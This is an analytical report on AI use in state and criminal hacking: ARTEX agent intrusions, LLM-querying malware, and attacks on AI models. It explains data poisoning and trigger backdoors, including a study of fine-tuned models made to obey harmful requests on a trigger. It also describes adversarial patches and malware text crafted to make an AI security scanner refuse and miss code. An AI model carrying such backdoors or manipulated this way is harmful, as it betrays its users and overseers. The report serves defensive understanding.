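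Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that the hackers had invented nothing new. Other critics compared the model to Metasploit, a toolkit that has automated parts of hacking for two decades. Some complained that Anthropic had published no server addresses or other traces that outsiders could check. Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. The change was in how much a few people could do at once. The hackers succeeded in only a handful of 30 attempts, which was a fair reason for doubt in 2025. Since then, US agencies, which don't sell AI models, have described many more break-ins with AI tools.

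### Malware that queries a model

Russian hackers had tried something simpler a few months earlier. In July 2025 CERT-UA described LAMEHUG, malware that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies from a hijacked account, posing as a ministry official. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, the GRU group.

The LAMEHUG malware contained written descriptions of tasks instead of ready-made commands. It sent the descriptions to a Chinese language model hosted on the American website Hugging Face, then ran the commands the model returned to collect information about the computer and copy documents. In November of that year, Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, wrote that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

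The technique leaves fewer suspicious commands in the file for a virus scanner to find, and traffic to a well-known AI website may not stand out. But LAMEHUG looks more like an experiment than a better way to steal documents. Its tasks were so simple that its makers could easily have written the commands themselves, and it became useless if the victim's network blocked the website or the website cancelled the hackers' access keys.

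### From planning to agents

In February 2026 Google reported that APT31, which US prosecutors tie to China's Ministry of State Security, had used Gemini, Google's AI model, to analyse software flaws and plan tests against specific American organisations. The hackers were trying out HexStrike, an open-source toolkit that lets a model operate hacking programs. Google closed the accounts. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said there was no sign that the attacks had succeeded, although Google has a limited view of what happens outside its own service. At that point Google had not seen any state group achieve a breakthrough with AI.

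In May Google described a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with the help of an AI model. Google thought it might have prevented a mass attack by finding the exploit first. This was a more advanced use of AI than APT31's planning, but the hackers were not working for a state.

The next report, in September, concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers hijacked a cloud resource and from there used agents to plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign. The operation took less than six hours. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the multi-agent systems that attackers are testing can manage scans and handle errors that once would have needed a person's attention. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks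 Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) says that thousands of credentials were stolen and describes the attackers as cybercriminals, so this case is not evidence of what Chinese or Russian state hackers can do, although they could use the same methods.

Google also suspects that UNC6508, the China-linked cluster that spied on a medical research institution's email, ran open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines. Anyone can download such a model and run it themselves, so no AI company would have a log of what the hackers asked it to do. To recover a record of those requests, investigators would have to find the machines before the hackers wiped them. The machines' owner would also pay for the computing. If careful spies commonly work this way, the cases that Anthropic and Google publish will overrepresent less careful ones.

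### ARTEX

In the summer of 2026 a Chinese cybersecurity engineer released ARTEX, a free tool that made agents of this kind available to anyone. It is designed for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of specialised agents turns it into commands and carries them out. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, puts the release in July. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August and adds that The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua.

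In October Li said that malicious hackers had abused the tool. Li denied responsibility for their crimes and took the code down. By then many people had copied it, and a paid version is also available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes any behind a firewall.

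ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to American models such as Claude and GPT or Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators have analysed, especially DeepSeek's cheaper "Flash" versions.

According to the FBI, hackers have used ARTEX since at least August against many sectors, including government, semiconductors and defence. In some intrusions, they gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. The FBI names no defence company and doesn't say whether any attacks on that sector succeeded. Its most detailed cases involve other targets. Criminals used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and hackers used it in a supply-chain compromise that affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup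 service.

One version of the FBI alert says that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later says that it led only to "attempted sign-ins" at that many. The FBI may have corrected the alert.

Many of the techniques in the FBI's list are familiar from older state operations. In some cases the agents added their own credentials to cloud applications that the victim had already approved, as Silk Typhoon did. They also forged an administrator's token with keys that the owner had failed to replace, which resembles the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that ARTEX, HexStrike and similar tools let hackers attack more organisations, more quickly and by more routes, but with the same methods and through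 the same flaws.

That supports what the critics said about GTG-1002's methods. But it also means a criminal with little training can now use techniques that were once a sign of a skilled group.

### The aerospace intrusion

On 16 November Google reported that hackers had used an AI hacking tool in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Of the known cases of hackers using AI agents, this is the most likely to have involved a defence supplier. The victim may not have been one, however, because aerospace companies also make airliners and commercial satellites.

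DiMolfetta describes Chinese and North Korean hackers who use AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. This general description doesn't attribute this intrusion to either country, though the publicity around Google's report makes it easy to assume that China was responsible. We also can't tell what the hackers wanted from their use of an AI tool. They could have been looking for aircraft designs, customer records or something to sell.

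Google's assessment had changed a lot since February. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says in its subtitle that agentic activity has crossed "a significant threshold". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state groups and criminals are adopting AI throughout their operations. The main change is that AI tools now carry out real intrusions as well as helping to plan them.

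### The CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department

Hackers broke into systems at several American agencies in the same month. NBC News reported on 20 November that hackers had entered an Agriculture Department system used to pay farmers. The same day, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating a breach of its nationwide crime database, the National Crime Information Center. On 24 November, The New York Times reported a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse publicly available information. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026) summarises all three reports.

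On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials now considered hackers tied to China the most likely culprits, and that the hackers had used ARTEX. Officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had entered the CIA's system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). But for the FBI and the Agriculture Department, some officials and experts said only that China-linked hackers using ARTEX were likely responsible, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026). It was unclear how serious the breaches were.

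Officials have publicly confirmed much less. CISA wrote on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI hacking tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. It would not say how many federal agencies the hackers had hit (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The day after the Times story, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-run campaigns since at least October whose targets included government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI did not identify the agencies or the hackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

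| System | On the record | From unnamed officials or sources | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and ODNI analysis system | CIA declined to comment | Break-in by China-linked hackers; officials "quite confident" | Unclassified; analyses public and commercial data |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | FBI director cited an ongoing investigation | Break-in, probably by China-linked hackers using ARTEX | Crime database for police |
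| Agriculture Department | The department reported a cybersecurity incident | Break-in, probably by China-linked hackers using ARTEX | Payments to farmers |

Reuters could not verify the Times report. CISA declined to comment on it, and the White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately reply, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

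Some coverage made the breaches sound worse than the evidence supports. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* refers to "classified" CIA and FBI systems, but the Reuters text below it mentions only "sensitive networks". People with direct knowledge of the CIA breach contradict the headline. *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (Inquisitr, 2026) recounts that a CIA official and an ODNI official both said the breach had not affected classified systems. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) and *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) each cite a source who said the same.

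These officials and sources are all anonymous, and the agencies have an interest in reassuring the public. But their accounts agree, and the published reports contain no contrary evidence. The FBI database is a tool for police across the country, and the Agriculture Department's system pays farmers, so neither is a classified intelligence network. The hackers probably did not reach classified systems in the CIA case, and there is no good evidence that they did in the other two.

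An unclassified system can still be useful to a spy. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that hackers who can see what analysts search for get a good idea of US intelligence priorities and blind spots. The CIA's system draws on satellite images and commercial data. Bernstein said such systems are hard to protect because they must stay connected to the internet. Nobody has reported that the hackers took or altered an AI model there.

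News reports have also mixed up break-ins with ordinary failures. Starks lists an intrusion at the NSA among the recent cases, but according to Xinhua, officials said a cyberattack did not cause the 17 November outage of the agency's classified internal network. Officials blamed technical problems for most of that month's other government outages too.

### When a break-in takes three hours

The hackers behind BRICKSTORM stayed in their victims' networks for more than a year on average, which gave defenders many chances to notice them. An ARTEX intrusion, by contrast, could start and finish overnight, before staff at a supplier that checks security alerts each morning have seen any sign of it. Large defence contractors have people on duty around the clock, but a 20-person maker of circuit boards usually doesn't.

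The FBI therefore advises organisations to automate the first response. Software should cancel a stolen login and cut off an affected machine immediately, and people can review the decision afterwards. A false alarm might stop production in a factory or, more dangerously, lock an officer out of a command-and-control system during an operation. CISA recommends naming people in advance who can take tested emergency measures without waiting for approval. That is safer for equipment that has to keep running, but it works only if one of those people is available when an attack happens.

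ARTEX is also good at finding overlooked systems. The FBI's examples are supplier portals, old services, the servers behind mobile apps, and applications that different parts of a company built separately. A defence contractor may have dozens of these, because it exchanges orders and drawings with many smaller firms. The FBI warns that agents can map which organisations trust each other, then use a weakly protected supplier to reach a more valuable company. Chinese and Russian hackers already did this by hand, but studying each supplier took time. If software does that work, seeming unimportant is less likely to protect a small company.

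Installing fixes quickly also becomes more urgent. ARTEX typically tries many exploits for known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. A supplier that installs updates once a month gives an automated attacker weeks to find those flaws, and the attacker no longer needs to decide in advance which suppliers are worth checking.

Constantin reports, however, that Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said hackers who move this fast are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic that can set off alerts. In the FBI's list of observed attacks, security software on the victims' machines blocked the agents when they tried to move to the servers that control logins.

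Ordinary defences therefore still help. Separating networks, as the Dutch defence ministry had done with its research network, can stop an automated intruder as well as a human one. Even with administrator access, the hackers still have to find valuable files and copy them out.

Spies who want to stay in a network for years have good reason not to use ARTEX in its usual form. They could instead use agents to find a way in within a few hours, then switch to slower methods once inside. Defenders who mistook the noisy first stage for a failed criminal attack might miss what followed. This is only a possibility, but Microsoft has said that Salt Typhoon, a group known for patient spying, is among the state-aligned Chinese users of ARTEX.

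### Who was using the tool?

ARTEX makes it harder for investigators to tell hacking groups apart. Spies and bank robbers can run the same code with the same model, which may choose the same commands for both. Agents can work all night, so the hours of activity are weak evidence of the operator's time zone. A model is also less likely than a person to make a mistake such as the misspelling in UNC6508's "Patroit" rule.

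ARTEX's Chinese origin is not evidence that its operator is Chinese, because anyone could download the tool for free and hackers anywhere can rent a Chinese model cheaply. The FBI describes ARTEX's users as "a variety of malicious cyber actors". An analyst who grouped intrusions by tool alone might put the South Korean bank thefts and the CIA breach in one threat cluster, though their operators were probably unrelated.

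The FBI has published signs that help distinguish ARTEX from other AI tools. For example, ARTEX may include its own name in the line of text that identifies a program to a server. Users can change that line, and it identifies only the tool, not who is using it. The FBI also lists about 100 internet addresses connected with recent attacks, though other people may now be using some of those addresses.

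Better evidence can come from the attackers' own servers. SpyCloud, a security firm in Texas, gave The New York Times research on a server that the hackers in the government breaches appeared to have rented. Because people give ARTEX its goals in ordinary language, a recovered installation could reveal an operator's aims more directly than malware does. It might contain a list of targets, stolen passwords and the instructions to the agents. Even so, hackers working for many different employers could have a list of American agencies, and a careful operator could plant one to mislead investigators.

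AI companies may have other useful records, such as who paid for an account and where the customer connected from. But Western investigators may be unable to get these records if a Chinese or Russian company provides the model.

The case for Chinese involvement in the November breaches therefore depends on evidence beyond the use of ARTEX. Officials spoke of early signs on 24 November and were more confident by 4 December, but they have not published their reasons. The China analyst Dakota Cary told the Times that China's security services are "often some of the first" to adopt better hacking tools. That makes their use of ARTEX unsurprising, but it doesn't show who used the tool against a particular agency.

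## Attacks on AI models and training data

In most of the intrusions described so far, hackers targeted passwords, email, source code and servers. An attacker who reached the AI model could make it give wrong answers at a chosen moment while the system kept running. Researchers have shown since at least 2014 that they can fool a trained model by controlling its input. No public evidence shows that any of the Chinese or Russian operations in the earlier sections altered a military model in service.

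### Four ways to attack a model

A model that recognises vehicles learns from labelled pictures. During training, a program gives it a picture, compares its answer with the label, and slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right answer more likely next time. The model learns whatever patterns help it match the labels, and nobody writes those patterns down.

Data poisoning changes what the model learns. If an attacker adds wrong labels at random, the model gets worse at everything, and its developers will probably notice when they test it. A more careful attacker might add pictures of tanks with a certain yellow symbol and label them all as lorries. The model may then learn to classify anything with the symbol as a lorry but still recognise tanks without it.

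A model backdoor makes an image-recognition model respond the way an attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular symbol. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data. An intruder on the developer's servers could also replace the finished model with an altered copy, and a dishonest supplier could deliver a model that already has a backdoor. Developers test models on ordinary pictures, so they would miss the backdoor unless their test set happened to include the symbol.

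An attacker can also cause errors without altering the model by changing what its camera captures. Researchers do this with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that keeps a model from detecting the object it is stuck to. They use a computer to add a pattern to many pictures, measure the model's confidence that a vehicle is present, and gradually change the colours to lower that confidence. This works best with a copy of the target model, though a pattern made for one model sometimes works on another.

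A thief can steal a model without changing it, either by copying the file of weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers. US agencies blamed six Chinese companies for copying campaigns of the second kind. An outsider can't query a model on a closed military network, so stealing one would take an insider or a break-in.

| Route | What the attacker has to reach | When the owner might notice |
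|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data | In testing, if the damage is general |
| Model backdoor | The training data, the model file or the supplier | When the trigger appears, or never |
| Deceptive input | The scene in front of the sensor, and usually a similar model | When somebody compares the model's answer with the scene |
| Theft | The model file, or enough of the model's answers | If the copying leaves traces in logs |

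### How much poison a model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of the training data an attacker controls hardly matters. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, for example 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text to plant. The experiments, by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, were the largest of this kind at the time.

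Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document started with a normal passage, followed by a trigger phrase and a few hundred random words and word fragments. The poisoning was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size.

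The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.00016 per cent of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035 per cent of the roughly 12 billion used to train the smallest. If poisoning a model required 0.1 per cent of its training data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

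The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless effect, because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they created backdoors that would be more useful to an attacker. In one, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned two other models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, so that a trigger made them obey harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

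The results don't establish that such a backdoor would survive in a product. After initial training, companies train a language model further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this step. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant at that size.

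The researchers also put the poison into the data themselves, so the experiments don't measure how hard it would be for an outsider to do so. It may not be very hard if the model trains on public web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that training datasets take from Wikipedia. But a developer that filters its data would probably throw out documents full of random words, so a real attacker would need poison that looks more natural.

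A military image model usually learns from pictures that the armed forces or a contractor collected and labelled, so an attacker would need access to that process. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to this situation, and Souly and colleagues note that hostile people could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply such data. Hackers could also try to break into those contractors' systems over the internet. UNC6508's search for email about AI shows that Chinese hackers are interested in such work, but not that they want to sabotage it. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so their figure of 250 does not carry over to image models.

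### Fooling a camera in the air

Researchers have tested deceptive patterns on models that detect vehicles in overhead images. Whether the patterns appear to work depends heavily on how they are tested.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally added patches to aerial photographs and measured a vehicle detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms. The detector scored 56 per cent without patches and 6 per cent with a computed patch on each car's roof. A random pattern on the roof cut the score to 20 per cent, so most of the fall came from covering part of the car with something unusual. The computed pattern made a bigger difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 73 per cent with the computed patch and by 29 per cent with the random one.

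In these digital tests, strips on the ground around the car lowered the detector's confidence even more than a patch on the roof, but the roof patch did better with real cars. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The real cars stood or drove in view of a camera about 40 metres up and a drone at about 60 metres, and the patches lowered the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. Woo and Lee's table of these results cites an older paper by Du and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), which used the same measure, so the numbers may not be new evidence. Even with lower confidence, the detector may still report the car.

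Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) got weaker results from a stricter test in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They allowed only colours that their printer could reproduce and decals that would fit on a flat part of a vehicle. They tested the decals in simulated aerial images and compared each one with a control decal of the same size. Against four object detectors, the computed decals succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the control. They calculate that between half and nine-tenths of the apparent successes came merely from having an object on the vehicle. Studies without such a control can make a patch look far more effective than it is.

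The decals did much better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing a box around each vehicle. They beat the control by almost 60 percentage points against the most vulnerable model but had almost no effect on others. An attacker who doesn't know which model the enemy uses therefore can't predict whether a decal will work.

The decals also worked much less often at a distance. Against one segmentation model, a decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up and almost directly overhead. At 50 to 63 metres it succeeded in under 4 per cent, because the camera could no longer make out the fine pattern. The decals failed completely when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical. Reconnaissance drones usually fly much higher than 63 metres. Attack drones get closer to their targets but often approach from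 the side.

Shrestha and colleagues also computed a separate decal for each of 24 images, and every decal worked. A single decal that had to suit all vehicles, heights and positions worked on only 42 per cent of the same images. An attacker in the field would need this general-purpose kind, because they can't know in advance exactly what the camera will see.

Finally, Shrestha and colleagues printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that represented the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably lower than 13.3 per cent. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which predicted about 12 per cent. The decal worked once, at a distance shorter than the simulated range. They warn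 against applying the 13.3 per cent limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Developers can also train detectors to resist patches. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a car detector on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars, so that it learned to recognise a car despite the patch. They used fewer than 1,000 training images, which matters because labelled aerial pictures are expensive. Under attack, the detector's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. The advantage held in tests with printed patches, but the main experiments used a fixed traffic camera, and detecting cars from one is much easier than from a military drone.

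Some researchers have military uses in mind. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that resemble ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage but also make detectors less likely to recognise a person. *VFACamou* (2026) describes an attempt to do the same for clothing seen from a moving drone. Soldiers who wore such patterns would be attacking an AI model without hacking. Hackers could still help by stealing the enemy's model so that the designers could test their patterns on it.

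### SABER

The laboratory results are weak evidence about military equipment, which may combine several sensors and operate in dust, rain and smoke. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme to find out more. DARPA's *SABER* says researchers usually test attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. It adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks "in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield AI remain "largely unknown".

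The programme is building a red team, a group that attacks a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses. Its targets are an uncrewed ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (laser distance measurement) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on several sensors. Attacking several sensors is much harder than attacking one camera, because a printed pattern that works against a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one.

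DARPA also varies how much it tells the red team about the systems, to measure how much inside knowledge helps. Keeping a model secret offers little protection if the red team can do serious damage without a copy of it. Otherwise, the model file is one of the most important things for a defence company to guard.

SABER combines specialists in ordinary hacking with specialists in deceiving models. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that people have focused too much on the model itself. An attacker could also alter the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training process. The programme was planned to last about two years, with nine months of exercises on ground vehicles followed by nine months on drones.

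### What attackers have done

Criminals and companies have carried out most known attacks on AI systems outside the laboratory. Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier (most advanced) models during 2025 by any of the state groups it tracks. It had seen many attempts to copy its Gemini models by prompting them, but attributed these to researchers and private companies around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

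Google would not normally see an attack on a military model inside a classified network, so its statement tells us little about such attacks.

By May, attackers had turned to the software around AI models. In late March, a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with several widely used programs, including LiteLLM, which connects a company's applications to AI models from different providers. Anyone who installed the altered version also installed malware that stole passwords and cloud access keys. The group made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs. The attack was a supply-chain compromise, like SolarWinds, and did not involve poisoned training data. Google reported stolen keys in these cases but no altered models, and judged that frontier models remained "highly resilient to direct compromise".

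The LiteLLM program holds the keys to a company's AI accounts. Google warned that an intruder with such access could use the company's own models to find and collect sensitive files. A state group could use the same method against defence suppliers that use AI.

Attackers next began stealing the models themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a summary of Google's September report, describes several extortion cases in which attackers stole proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group threatened to publish a healthcare company's model and drug research unless the company paid. Google did not connect these thefts with the LiteLLM compromise. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google also named espionage as a motive for attacks on AI systems, but the thefts described in detail were for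 money.

The September findings also include deceptive inputs from real attacks. Some malware contained text that looked like extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make an AI security scanner refuse to read further and miss the malicious code below. Attackers can do this without access to the scanner's model if they correctly guess what it will refuse.

In the best-known state example, which involved no computers, Russia laid car tyres across the wings of its bombers, as satellite images showed in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The tyres may also have been meant to protect the bombers from small drones, and there are no public figures on how well they worked for either purpose.

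### Spies and the AI companies

Former US officials expect China to try harder to steal AI models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen behind. The witnesses wanted the intelligence agencies to do more to protect AI companies.

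Some of these companies supply the military as well as the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A thief who copied one of their general models would not automatically get the version that an armed force had adapted to its own data. But the two versions would probably share many weaknesses, which the thief could look for in the stolen copy.

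Witnesses at a June hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said that China was working to acquire and replicate American AI. Defense One's account of the hearing describes no case in which Chinese hackers stole a frontier model. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another hearing that China combines hacking with human spies, academic partnerships and investments. These warnings are plausible, but they are informed opinion more than evidence of particular thefts.

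The clearest case of theft from an AI company involved an employee. *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* (Macias, 2026) reports a former CIA officer's account of an engineer who stole AI secrets from Google and used them to build a company. US prosecutors charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024. The files they described concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Defences against outside hackers would not stop an employee like Ding, who already has permission to open many files.

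In April the chairmen of two US House committees opened a joint investigation into the security risks of using Chinese AI models. A company that trains a model can put a backdoor in it without breaking into anything, and users who download the weights can't easily detect it. Defence suppliers therefore have reason to be careful about where their models come from, but the investigation is not evidence that any Chinese model has a backdoor.

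### Rare or unseen?

The lack of public cases could mean that states seldom attack military models, or that such attacks go unnoticed. It is good evidence that attacks are rare only if an attack would probably have become public.

Hackers have practical reasons to use such attacks rarely. Inside a defence contractor, they can copy designs and email that are useful immediately. If they poison the training data instead, they may have to wait months for an uncertain result, and the developers could accidentally remove the poisoned examples while cleaning the data. To use a backdoor like the one with the yellow symbol, an army would then have to paint the symbol on its vehicles, ideally while keeping the reason secret from thousands of soldiers. Tampering could also alert the victim, and the hackers could lose the access they were using to spy. Jammers and decoys are simpler, and they work against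 many systems at once.

A state that had planted a backdoor would have good reason to save it for a war. Volt Typhoon's years of quiet access to American infrastructure suggest that China is willing to wait. Even an active attack might look like an ordinary mistake, because image models often miss vehicles, and few people are looking for deliberate tampering. Bastian told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to test battlefield AI already in service for such weaknesses. The US Army's audit of NGC2 mainly concerned ordinary security flaws, such as poor control over who can see what. An army that found a poisoned model would probably keep it secret.

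The lack of known cases is better evidence that attacks are rare for some methods than for others. Printed patches have to be visible to a camera, and both sides in Ukraine film and capture large numbers of vehicles. If either army used patches widely, somebody would probably have published a picture by now, so patches are probably rare. For backdoors, the lack of cases is much weaker evidence. Useful backdoors are difficult to plant, so there are probably few or none in military models today, but almost nobody could prove that.

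Undetected theft is more likely, because a model keeps working normally after somebody copies it. The victims of the thefts described in Google's September report learned of them at least partly because the criminals demanded money, which spies would not do. Chinese hackers have repeatedly copied source code from technology companies, and model weights are no harder to copy once they have access, although the largest models are so big that the transfer might be noticed.

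Developers can detect a swapped model file by calculating a digital fingerprint of the finished model and checking it before each use. The fingerprint would not reveal data that was poisoned before training. To make that easier to find, developers need to keep the training data, record who labelled each picture, and have a second team relabel a sample. If a model behaves strangely in the field, investigators can then train a new one without the suspicious pictures and see whether the fault disappears.

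## Security audits and rules for military AI

Some of the most detailed public audit findings on an AI-enabled defence system are about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new battlefield platform. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, for tasks such as planning, radio communications and drone operations. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

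### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot control who sees what". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, including classified information, whatever their clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters story, adds that the platform ran other companies' applications without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment.

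Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy could likely gain lasting access without detection. According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), he also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Lacking both access controls and logs was more dangerous than lacking either one. Hackers stole a login to Ukraine's Delta system in 2022, but a developer said it gave them only limited access. On NGC2, in the state Chiulli found it, one stolen login would have given access to everything, and investigators would have had no record of what the thief viewed. The 200 flaws are less alarming than they sound, because code scanners flag many faults that nobody can exploit. No intruder is publicly reported to have used any of these weaknesses, but without logs the Army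 might not have noticed one.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which doesn't answer Chiulli's criticism of the whole system and the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort through and mitigate the flaws. The headline of Collins's article goes further than Garciga did, because a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the flaw.

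Early prototypes often lack security features, and the memo's bluntness suggests that the Army's internal checks were working. But soldiers were already using the software with live weapons. On 30 September, Anduril said howitzer crews had fired 26 live missions with it during an exercise in Colorado.

### From prototype to the whole Army

Congress wanted more proof before fully funding NGC2's development. In December 2025, the draft defence authorisation act for 2026 proposed withholding half the money until the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, sent lawmakers a report, according to The Washington Times (2025).

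The Army expanded its tests with two infantry divisions. In May 2026, one of them had to fight through cyber and electromagnetic attacks during an exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In June, the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, to lead the data layer that all units will share. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that the award falls under an agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. A common layer lets the Army fix a flaw once for all units, but an intruder who finds the flaw first can use it against every division.

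On 29 July, after a large exercise in the Californian desert, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to roll out across the force. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) lists I Corps headquarters as the next to receive it. The general whose division tested the platform called it "functional but not optimized".

Officials at the exercise told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Army Cyber Command has run cyber defence assessments alongside the tests for the past year. In one case, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether hackers had compromised it.

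These checks address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. It is harder to tell whether the Army has solved the other problems, because the officials did not explain in their published remarks who can now see classified data or whether the system logs each user's actions. The Army also announced that its soldiers had faced simulated cyberattacks, but did not say how many succeeded.

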